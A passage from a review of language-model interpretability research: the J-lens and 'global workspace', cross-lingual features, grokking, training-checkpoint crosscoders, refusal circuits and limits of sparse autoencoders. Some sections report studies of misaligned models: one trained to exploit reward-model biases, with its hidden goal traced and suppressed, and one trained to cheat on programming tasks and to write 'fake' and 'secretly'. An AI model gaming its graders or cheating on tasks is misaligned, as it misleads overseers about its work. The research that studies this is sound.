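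The part inside never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors contribute more than random directions would.

Those 25 words usually represent far fewer ideas. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which of them appeared among the lens's top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those the model had already read appeared across the layers, with only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including animals the model had not read yet. The model seems to represent the category through many of its members at once. When the list switched to another category, the first category's words dropped out of the top 25 within a few items.

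### Do later steps use these concepts?

On "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens shows the hidden results in the order the calculation needs them. In Claude Opus 4.5, 21 reaches the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only near the end. Without using the lens, the researchers then changed each value using the average difference in activity between prompts with different intermediate results. Each change altered the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown that value.

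They also swapped concepts directly. They measured how much of two J-lens vectors an activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging 21 for 63 made the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Exchanging 42 for 63 made it favour 70, which is 63 + 7. The same number leads to different answers depending on which step it replaces, so later steps compute with it rather than just repeat it. Exchanging "doubled" for "tripled" also gave 70, from 21 × 3 + 7, so the model can recombine operations as well as operands.

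The first addition doesn't seem to use the J-space. Exchanging 4 or 17 for another number there had essentially no effect on the answer. This fits with Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit, which uses specialised lookup features.

Across 50 two-step questions, the swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the question about webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. A single rhyming couplet also gave a clear example of backward planning. The model was going to end its line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" at the start of the line made it write "morning light" instead.

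To test whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the hidden concept, the researchers built a second representation of each concept without the lens, by averaging activity over prompts that implied the concept through different clues. They split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger outside part changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they prevented the change from spreading into the J-space. This is stronger evidence of a causal role than the swaps alone, because the concept representations came from a different method.

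### One concept, many questions

The test closest to the question about Texas uses France. In the version in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model answers questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency. The researchers made the same edit for every question, replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model kept a separate representation of the country for each type of question, one edit should not have changed all four answers.

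This is the most direct evidence of reuse so far, because several different operations read the same representation and each handles the new contents correctly. The addition feature that also worked in a journal citation showed one operation used in two settings.

The result is much weaker for other concepts. Gurnee and colleagues tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap made the right new answer the model's first choice in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. Over all four categories, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were barely present in the lens before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that don't match the words for them.

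The model's weights also suggest that it uses J-lens vectors widely. MLPs in the middle layers amplify these vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small group of attention heads copies them between positions. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of such heads, the model's next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But the model's success rate at naming a concept they had inserted while it read the prompt fell from 54% to 9%.

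### What the model does without the J-space

The model can represent information in a form that these edits don't change. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and used them to replace the name of each passage's language with another. With "Spanish" replaced by "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave the franc instead of the peseta as the old currency. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

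"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's appearance there is not evidence that the model is using it for the current task. The model also seems to share only some of its representations across tasks, since it has one representation of the language for answering questions and apparently another for writing.

Sometimes a concept appears in the lens only when a question requires it. Sonnet can continue a text and break its lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When it was asked for the width of one passage, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions in the prompt, and it answered 46. Replacing every number in the forties with one in the sixties changed the answer to 65, but not where the model broke its lines.

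To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning rather than its output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected, and most ordinary text prediction changed little. Performance on school maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

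"Reasoning" describes what was lost only approximately, because performance on translation, summaries and trivia questions also fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic, but admit that they can't predict which tasks will survive. They suggest that a task could be defined as automatic for a model if it doesn't depend on the J-space. Automatic tasks would then survive by definition, so the individual results are more informative than the label "automatic".

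### A shared store or a collection of useful concepts?

The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a limited channel through which specialised brain processes share selected information. Global workspace theory is an account of human consciousness, but the paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic published three invited commentaries together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

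Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see close parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace in their limited capacity and in how many processes use the same representation. They also note that the brain sustains its workspace through loops between regions and stays active without input, while a transformer runs through its layers once per token and computes only in response to input. Their theory predicts dedicated neurons, whereas J-space directions share units with everything else the model represents. They add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations.

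In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown concepts entering the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as the theory predicts. Gurnee and colleagues responded by blending the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the model's activity followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled close to one country or the other. The main measurement didn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that the activity really changes at the depth where the lens starts to produce sensible words.

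Butlin and colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for reports and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream also connects separate specialised modules, as the original theory requires. They find strong support for the weakest claim but aren't convinced of the other two.

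Their main reason is that the J-lens selects directions with a large effect on later words. Such directions will probably have a wide influence inside the model even if they have little else in common. Concepts useful for arithmetic and for fiction might work through separate mechanisms, and the lens would still find both. The results for attention heads are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. This objection matters more for calling the J-space a workspace than for abstraction, because four circuits can reuse the concept "France" whether or not it belongs to a unified store.

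### An independent replication

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, says there is "overwhelming" evidence that models store intermediate results in a readable form. Nanda is less sure of the finer claims about the structure of the J-space, some of which may have other explanations or may not generalise to other models. With two junior researchers, Nanda repeated several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens built from only 25 texts.

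| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying unrelated text | Moderate success |
| Dividing the layers into early, middle and late blocks | Similar but less clean |
| Finding and swapping concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Finding the intended word behind a typo | Replicated |
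| Finding the concept behind a set of associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked high |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the hidden step |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step questions leaves room for a simpler explanation. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Swapping France for China would then move the answer towards Beijing without a second step of reasoning. In Claude, swaps of the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Qwen didn't show this difference. Nanda suspects that the questions given to Qwen were too easy, and that the failures on rhymes and arithmetic reflect experimental error or a weaker model. The replication is therefore stronger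 evidence for shared, readable concepts than for chains of reasoning built from them.

Nanda also doubts some evidence that the model represents concepts in English. When Sonnet 4.5 gives the opposite of "小" (small), the lens shows "big" as well as "大", and replacing the English words with "long" and "longer" changes the Chinese answer to "长" (long). But English words may rank high simply because their vectors are longer, and vectors for the same word in two languages probably overlap.

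The replication also had a new finding, that on ambiguous sentences the lens showed Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally recognised a pun. When the researchers subtracted the vectors for these phrases, it could instead praise eggs as a breakfast. The vectors might represent a step the model is about to take, which would make them closer to an abstract procedure than "France" is. But the researchers chose their test prompts by hand, and just removing the vectors, rather than subtracting them more strongly, had little effect.

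### Missing words and noisy layers

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and a concept without a common name may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template lens" from the model's average activity just before it would say a given word. Replacing this lens's vector for Tchaikovsky with its vector for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. The same swap failed with J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names. However, the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the final answer too early.

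The lens also lists words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model connects them. Nor would it show which of two people is tall, the kind of link that binding mechanisms provide. When the researchers used J-lens vectors as the nodes of an attribution graph, most of the influence on the output flowed through the remainder, which the lens can't translate into words.

In roughly the first third of the model, the lens produces mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens can't read them. One of two later versions, the R-lens, tries to improve results in the early layers. It replaces ordinary gradients with layerwise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing the credit for an output among the parts that produced it.

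The J++ lens, the more reliable version that Anthropic reported in October 2026, adopts this change and deals with another source of noise. The original lens gives every position in its sample equal weight, even though some have very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard bad clusters. It also filters out words that appear for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it in place of the original lens without changing anything else.

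### Describing an activation in sentences

Natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, are not limited to single words. One model describes an activation in ordinary text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Researchers train the two together and score each description by how accurately the second model rebuilds the activation. Sentences can express relations that a list of words can't, but the method needs much more computation and can invent details. The second model may learn to read a false statement as a code for something real, and training then rewards the false statement.

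The autoencoder's developers checked it on a case where they could predict the result, a model's unspoken recognition that a prompt is a test. Gurnee and colleagues repeated these checks with a simple J-lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation". The score rose when researchers steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards treating a conversation as a test, and fell when they rewrote test prompts to look like ordinary use. The two methods also largely agreed on individual positions. The J-lens score was higher at a position the autoencoder had flagged than at one it had not in about 85% of comparisons. Nanda treats this agreement as only modest support for both methods, since both probably depend on how the model represents words.

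The autoencoder and the J-lens gave different results for an English message from someone drinking vodka late at night, which Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. According to the autoencoder, the model represented the writer as Russian from the start of the prompt, before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no words related to Russia at those positions. The lens may have missed a real concept, or the autoencoder may have reported one that wasn't there. The comparison can't show which happened because it treated the autoencoder's findings as correct.

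## Does abstraction grow with model size and training?

Most of the findings so far come from studies of single, fully trained models. These studies can show that a model has a general mechanism, but not when it formed or whether larger models have more such mechanisms. Testing the claim by Lindsey and colleagues that abstraction grew with scale therefore requires comparing models, preferably ones that differ only in size.

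### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

The main evidence is the overlap between the features active on a paragraph and those active on its translation. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large between Chinese and either English or French. English and French share an alphabet and many word fragments, so similar spelling could explain some of their overlap. The result for Chinese is the most persuasive because spelling can hardly explain it.

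Lindsey and colleagues don't name the smaller model. It is probably the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues describe. If so, size is only one of several differences between it and the larger model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pretraining only | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
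| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

A model that had read more Chinese might show the same improvement without being any larger. The overlap also depends on which features the transcoders contain. A larger transcoder may split a general feature for "large" into separate English and French ones, which would make Haiku's overlap look too small. But having more active features makes chance matches more common. If every paragraph activated a random 10% of the features in a layer, two paragraphs would have an overlap of about 5%, and at 20% the overlap would be about 11%. The baseline of unrelated paragraphs helps reveal this effect.

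Haiku's higher reconstruction error could also make the model look more universal across languages than it is, if the activity its transcoder misses is mostly specific to one language. We can't tell which of these effects is largest. Training several transcoders of different sizes on each model would show how much the result depends on the transcoder.

The evidence that the reuse of addition features emerged with scale is weaker still, because Lindsey and colleagues tested for this reuse only in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models on sums presented on their own and found similar families of features in both. The smaller model's features were less precise, and it got 98.6% of the sums right, while Haiku got 100%. This suggests that the mechanism became more accurate with scale rather than first appearing in the larger model.

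The smaller model adds much better when the prompt starts with "calc:", whereas Haiku doesn't need the prefix. This does support the original claim, because the smaller model's ability may depend more on how the problem is written. To test this, researchers could look for the smaller model's addition features in citations and then swap them, as they did in Haiku.

### Comparisons within model families

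Open models often come in several sizes with similar architectures and training, so comparing them is fairer. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) compared three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the same multiple-choice questions in many languages and used the logit lens at intermediate layers to check whether the model favoured answers in the question's language or their English translations.

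The smallest models favoured English in the middle layers, while Gemma 2 27B favoured the language of the question from layer 22 onwards. Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to leave the shared space and work in a separate space for each language. If so, sharing decreases with size, the opposite of Anthropic's result.

The two results may be compatible, because Lim and colleagues assume that the shared space is the one closest to English. A larger model could keep a shared concept of "large" but add information about the output language earlier. The logit lens would then rank "grand" above "large" in a French prompt, even though the concept was the same.

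Their steering experiment gives more direct evidence that the English-like space is useful. Pushing the activity of smaller models towards English improved their answers, and pushing it away made them considerably worse. Larger models seemed to depend less on this space. They were more accurate overall, but their answers were not much more consistent across languages.

Other comparisons measure only behaviour. *ATLAS* (2025) found that larger models benefit more in one language from training on another. In *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), larger models in each family were better at using knowledge from one language in another, though the gains shrank as the models grew. Both results fit the idea that larger models share more concepts across languages, but a model could also transfer knowledge by linking separate concepts well.

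Model family may matter as much as size. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined five models and found that Gemma shared about 90% of its features between languages. In two Qwen models, the shared fraction instead rose steadily from layer to layer, following nearly the same curve in both.

Within a model family, the clearest effect of size is on planning. Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest reliably chose "an" to fit a word it had not yet written. For shared concepts, the evidence that larger models transfer knowledge better is stronger than the evidence about how they do it.

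### Grokking

Does an abstraction appear suddenly or build up gradually? The classic example of a sudden change is grokking, which researchers observed in small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition. In addition modulo 113, counting starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A network trains on only some of the possible sums. It soon gets all of these right but still fails on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen sums quickly rises to almost 100%.

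Lindsey and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues with discovering that such networks generalise by representing numbers on circles, and Nanda and colleagues with the "Clock" explanation of how they add them. The network represents a number a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. By multiplying these values for a and b, it obtains the cosine and sine of ω(a + b). It then scores each possible answer c by

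score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. Using several values of k widens the gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this multiplication step in GPT-J. Zhong and colleagues proposed a different solution, the "Pizza" algorithm, for some transformer architectures.

Nanda and colleagues followed the Clock mechanism through training and found that this general solution grew gradually while the network was still failing on unseen sums. Accuracy on those sums jumped only when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, had removed much of the memorised solution.

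Grokking is a limited guide to language models because the small network is trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums, while a language model is trained on far more varied text with much less repetition.

### Following features through training

To study the question in language models, researchers can compare checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did this with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several checkpoints at once. A crosscoder computes one set of feature activations

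f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c · x_c + b),

where x_c is the activity of checkpoint c on a text, W_enc,c contains the directions the features read at that checkpoint, and b is a constant. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activity from the same f. This avoids the problem of comparing features from separately trained tools, which affects the comparison between Haiku and the smaller model.

The researchers studied subject–verb agreement, for example whether a model prefers "the students are" to "the students is". For each feature i, they estimated the effect E of switching it off at each checkpoint, then calculated

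share_i,c = |E_i,c| / Σ_c′ |E_i,c′|.

A share of 1 means the feature matters only at that checkpoint. In Pythia 1B, a feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" and "performance", had shares of 0 after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.18 after 4 billion and 0.82 after 286 billion.

Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. At 1 billion tokens, its important features included detectors for word fragments, such as the "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion, they included a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Accuracy then levelled off, but abstract grammatical features continued to appear. OLMo 1B developed similarly over a much longer training run of 3 trillion tokens.

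BLOOM 1B was trained on many languages, so the researchers could also measure how much the languages came to share features for agreement. For each language, they took the ten features with the largest effects. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese was moderate after 6 billion training tokens, slightly lower after 55 billion and considerably higher after 341 billion. Performance was similar at the last two checkpoints, so the model was still developing shared features after its performance had stopped improving.

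Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the other languages, even at the end. Most of the overlap between Hindi and other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets, which are weak evidence of shared grammar. The researchers suggest that Hindi and Arabic overlap less because agreement is more complex in these languages. In Hindi, for example, a verb may agree with its object.

These results favour gradual change, but each feature has only one activation, computed from all the checkpoints together. If a feature's example texts are in five languages, we therefore can't tell whether the earliest checkpoint would have responded to all five. The effects are also estimates based on gradients, and the crosscoders cover only one middle layer of each model.

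Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when an abstraction forms. In grokking, accuracy improves after the general mechanism has started to develop, and in Pythia and BLOOM it levels off while the features are still changing. Some mechanisms, such as induction heads, do appear quickly.

### From particular harms to harmful requests

Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, but it may also create abstractions. Lindsey and colleagues looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that connect strongly to its general "harmful request" features across many prompts. Many of the features that feed into these general ones represent particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, and are mostly active in ordinary text. The general features respond to many kinds of harm, typically when a user makes an inappropriate request, and activate features that lead to a refusal.

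The researchers suggest that the model learned about separate harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning connected them. They also traced 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. These features fall loosely into several groups, so the model doesn't seem to rely on a single yes-or-no judgement about harm.

The evidence for when this abstraction formed is indirect. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. But a transcoder learns features from its training text, so if that text contains few refusals, the transcoder may miss these features even if the model has them. A crosscoder trained on the model before and after fine-tuning would be a better test.

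### Familiar names and the default refusal

Fine-tuning also trains a model to respond that it lacks information when it can't answer a question. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", where Michael Batkin is an invented name, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Pickleball". When a user asks in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model responds with an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of this person.

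In the graph, features for a conversation with the assistant activate "can't answer" features, so declining to answer is the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the graph probably misses part of the circuit.

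The circuit works across many names, but it tracks whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model knows the answer. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features until the model declined. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model declined without any intervention. The model seems to treat recognising a name as a sign that it can answer, a generalisation that is useful but sometimes wrong.

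### A model trained to please its graders

Researchers can study how an abstraction forms more directly by creating one deliberately. Marks and colleagues trained a model on fictional documents about flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. The documents said, for example, that the graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases but not others. The model increasingly exploited the others too, so it had learned something more general than the individual behaviors it was trained on.

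Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases. In pretraining text, it was active almost only in passages about the fictional study or the biases. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active in all 100 when they were formatted as conversations, whatever the subject, but in only one without that format. Fine-tuning had apparently tied the idea of pleasing graders to the assistant character.

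The next step was to suppress this and related features.

| Behaviour | Did the model train on it? | Effect of suppressing the features |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | No | Probability falls from about 48% to 12% |
| Telling users to call the emergency number when the subject is law | No | Frequency falls from 42% to 6% |
| Encouraging users to vote | Yes | Frequency falls from 56% to 0% |
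| Naming chocolate as the best ingredient for soup | Yes | The answer changes to "vegetables" |

The untrained behaviours are some of the best evidence of extension in this literature. The model had seen descriptions of these biases in training but had not been trained to exploit them, and it still exploited them, partly through the general features. The chocolate example shows that training can also produce a more specific mechanism. In that graph, the strongest paths ran directly from ordinary recipe features to "chocolate", and the path through the grader-bias features was weak. Suppressing the grader-bias features still changed the answer, so the model used both a general rule and a learned link between recipes and chocolate.

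### The J-space before and after post-training

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to compare a base model with the assistant made from it by post-training. In one prompt, a user mentions taking either 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. At the word "is", the lens shows "safe" in the assistant model for the lower dose and "dangerous" for the higher one. In the base model, it shows words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

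They found a similar difference in nine prompts in which a user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical help. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" rank high in both models during the reply. In the assistant model, they also rank high during the user's message. Unlike the base model, the assistant model no longer has to predict the user's next words, which may free the J-space at those positions for the assistant's reactions.

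The base model already had the concept of grief and could use it in a reply. Post-training mainly changed when the concept becomes active and whose point of view it reflects. This is a new use of an existing abstraction, so a new pattern in the J-space isn't by itself evidence of a new concept.

The J-lens also supports the finding about graders. In the model from Marks and colleagues, it showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of replies, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" It showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model.

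Another experiment used a model that researchers had trained first on documents about cheating on programming tasks, then on real programming tasks, where it learned to cheat, and finally for safety. After each stage, Gurnee and colleagues read its J-space at the start of replies to 40 ordinary programming requests. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already common after the documents alone. They became more common after the programming tasks and less common after safety training, but did not disappear. They did not appear when requests were about other subjects, so what the model had learned was still limited to programming.

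To test whether such changes affect behaviour, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" now appeared in its J-space in these situations. Removing the corresponding directions undid most of the improvement.

### What reasoning training changes

Reasoning models write long working before they answer, and often stop to reconsider with words such as "wait". Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, isolated what this training changes in the MLP layers. Instead of replacing those layers, they kept the base model's version and trained a transcoder to supply the difference:

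new MLP output ≈ base MLP output + transcoder output.

Describing the difference took far fewer features than describing the whole computation usually does. The adapters used 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders.

A language model classified about 48% of the features in a seven-billion-parameter model's adapter as general language and 37% as mathematics, science or code. Only 9% related directly to reasoning behaviour, such as revisiting an assumption. The researchers traced hesitation words to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these from the adapter shortened responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened responses and lowered accuracy only slightly.

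Hesitation also depends largely on computation that the base model already had, which suggests that this training redirected existing mechanisms more than it built new ones. But an adapter feature shows only where the MLP computation changed. The feature may represent a concept that the base model already had, and even a small change in the strength of a layer's output can appear as a feature. The adapters also use the reasoning model's attention layers unchanged, so they can't show how training altered those layers. This model learned by imitating 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and reinforcement learning might change more.

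## Are the features found by these tools the model's own concepts?

Ameisen and colleagues checked how general their own features are. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature was active on only some of them, and features seemed to become narrower as the cross-layer transcoder grew.

The effect of size is more worrying. The model was the same throughout, so the loss of generality came from the transcoder. If a larger transcoder can split one general feature into many narrow ones, we can't determine how many concepts the model has by counting features.

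### Splitting and absorption

When a larger transcoder replaces a general feature with several specific ones, researchers call it feature splitting. The training penalty helps explain why it happens. Suppose a small transcoder has one feature for saying "during", one for war and one for surgery. The phrase "during the war" then activates two features. A larger transcoder has room for one "during" feature specific to texts about war and another specific to surgery, and each can reproduce alone the activity that previously took two features. Because the penalty grows roughly with the number of active features, training favours the specific versions. With enough of them, the general feature may disappear.

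In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some of the examples it should cover. If a transcoder has a feature for New York, that feature can also produce the output of a general "U.S. city" feature, so one fewer feature needs to be active. Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. Suppressing this general feature in a question about New York would have no effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the model has no general concept of a U.S. city.

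A smaller transcoder gives more general features but captures less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that interpretable concepts exist at several levels of generality, and that researchers need a tool that can represent them all at once. One candidate is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which nests small sets of features inside larger ones.

### Who makes the abstraction in a supernode?

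For the published graphs, researchers dealt with splitting by merging related features into supernodes, so the general concept may exist only in their summary.

Some supernodes contain surprising features. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one feature in the Jordan supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. Ameisen and colleagues included it because it played the relevant role on that prompt. The supernode's label therefore describes what its features do on one prompt, and the same features may not belong together on another.

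Labels can also be wrong. For two-digit addition, operand plots show exactly when each feature is active, so the researchers could check the labels they had based only on sample texts. They found many mistakes. For example, they had mislabeled the lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. They suspect that labels such as "notions of largeness" similarly group together features that do different jobs at different depths. This is a serious concern because largeness is the main example of a concept shared between languages.

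One reply is that Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups of features before intervening, and an arbitrary group would be very unlikely to change "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the California group carries information about California. It doesn't show that the group functions as a unit in the model, because a collection of narrow features could produce the same answer on that prompt.

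The second reply is that splitting makes the measured generality a lower bound. Suppose the model has one concept that the transcoder splits into four equally common features, with one active at a time. Two unrelated prompts that both use the concept will then share a feature only a quarter of the time. By this argument, counting shared features could understate the overlap between languages in Claude.

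This works for comparing individual features, as long as they represent what they seem to, but not for supernodes, which can make a mechanism look more general than it is. The single "antonym" box did this for the three languages.

### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the tools also find readable features in a network that has learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and the researchers tested whether the explanation helped it identify the tokens that activate the feature.

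In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation, and the scores fell to about chance. One explanation they consider is that language is already sparse, since most concepts come up rarely, and even a random network preserves this structure.

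The researchers also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained models, while features in the random models mostly continued to respond to one or a few tokens. A readable label is therefore poor evidence of abstraction, but a feature that responds to "small", "petit" and "小" is much harder to explain as an accident of random weights.

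Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that other methods, including causal analyses, can also give misleading results on random networks. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty, and to test them against specific alternatives. Ma and Rui took a small step in that direction by reporting a confidence interval for their rhyme experiment.

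### Testing the tool instead of the model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether autoencoders recover known features, using artificial data built from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were far rarer than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They mostly found the most frequent features. If transcoders behave similarly, a model's rarer concepts are the most likely to be missing from graphs built with them.

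The researchers then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at or kept close to their random starting values. They fixed the directions that features write in one version and the directions that features detect in another. In a third, the written directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

| Measure | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
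|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Because the scores are so close, a good score on these measures isn't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. Its features could still be meaningful, since the restricted versions could also learn a lot. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is large, because two random vectors in Gemma's residual stream would have a similarity close to 0.

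Different training runs also produce different features. Paulo and Belrose, among others cited by Korznikov and colleagues, studied how sensitive autoencoders are to their settings and starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same problem in transcoders. Most features in the largest transcoders had no close match after retraining. If two different sets of features are equally accurate, they can't both be the complete list of a model's concepts.

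### When a concept is a curve

However, both sets could be different ways of dividing something that has no natural parts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025) gives an example from a counting task. To break lines at a fixed width, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track how many characters the current line contains. The model's states for successive counts lie along a smooth curve, and each feature covers only a section of it. The features look like separate concepts because each is active for a particular range of counts.

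A simplified example shows why the number of features is then arbitrary. Suppose a model represents counts from 0 to 99 as points on a circle, 3.6 degrees apart. A feature that points towards count m has an input of

cos(3.6° × (n − m))

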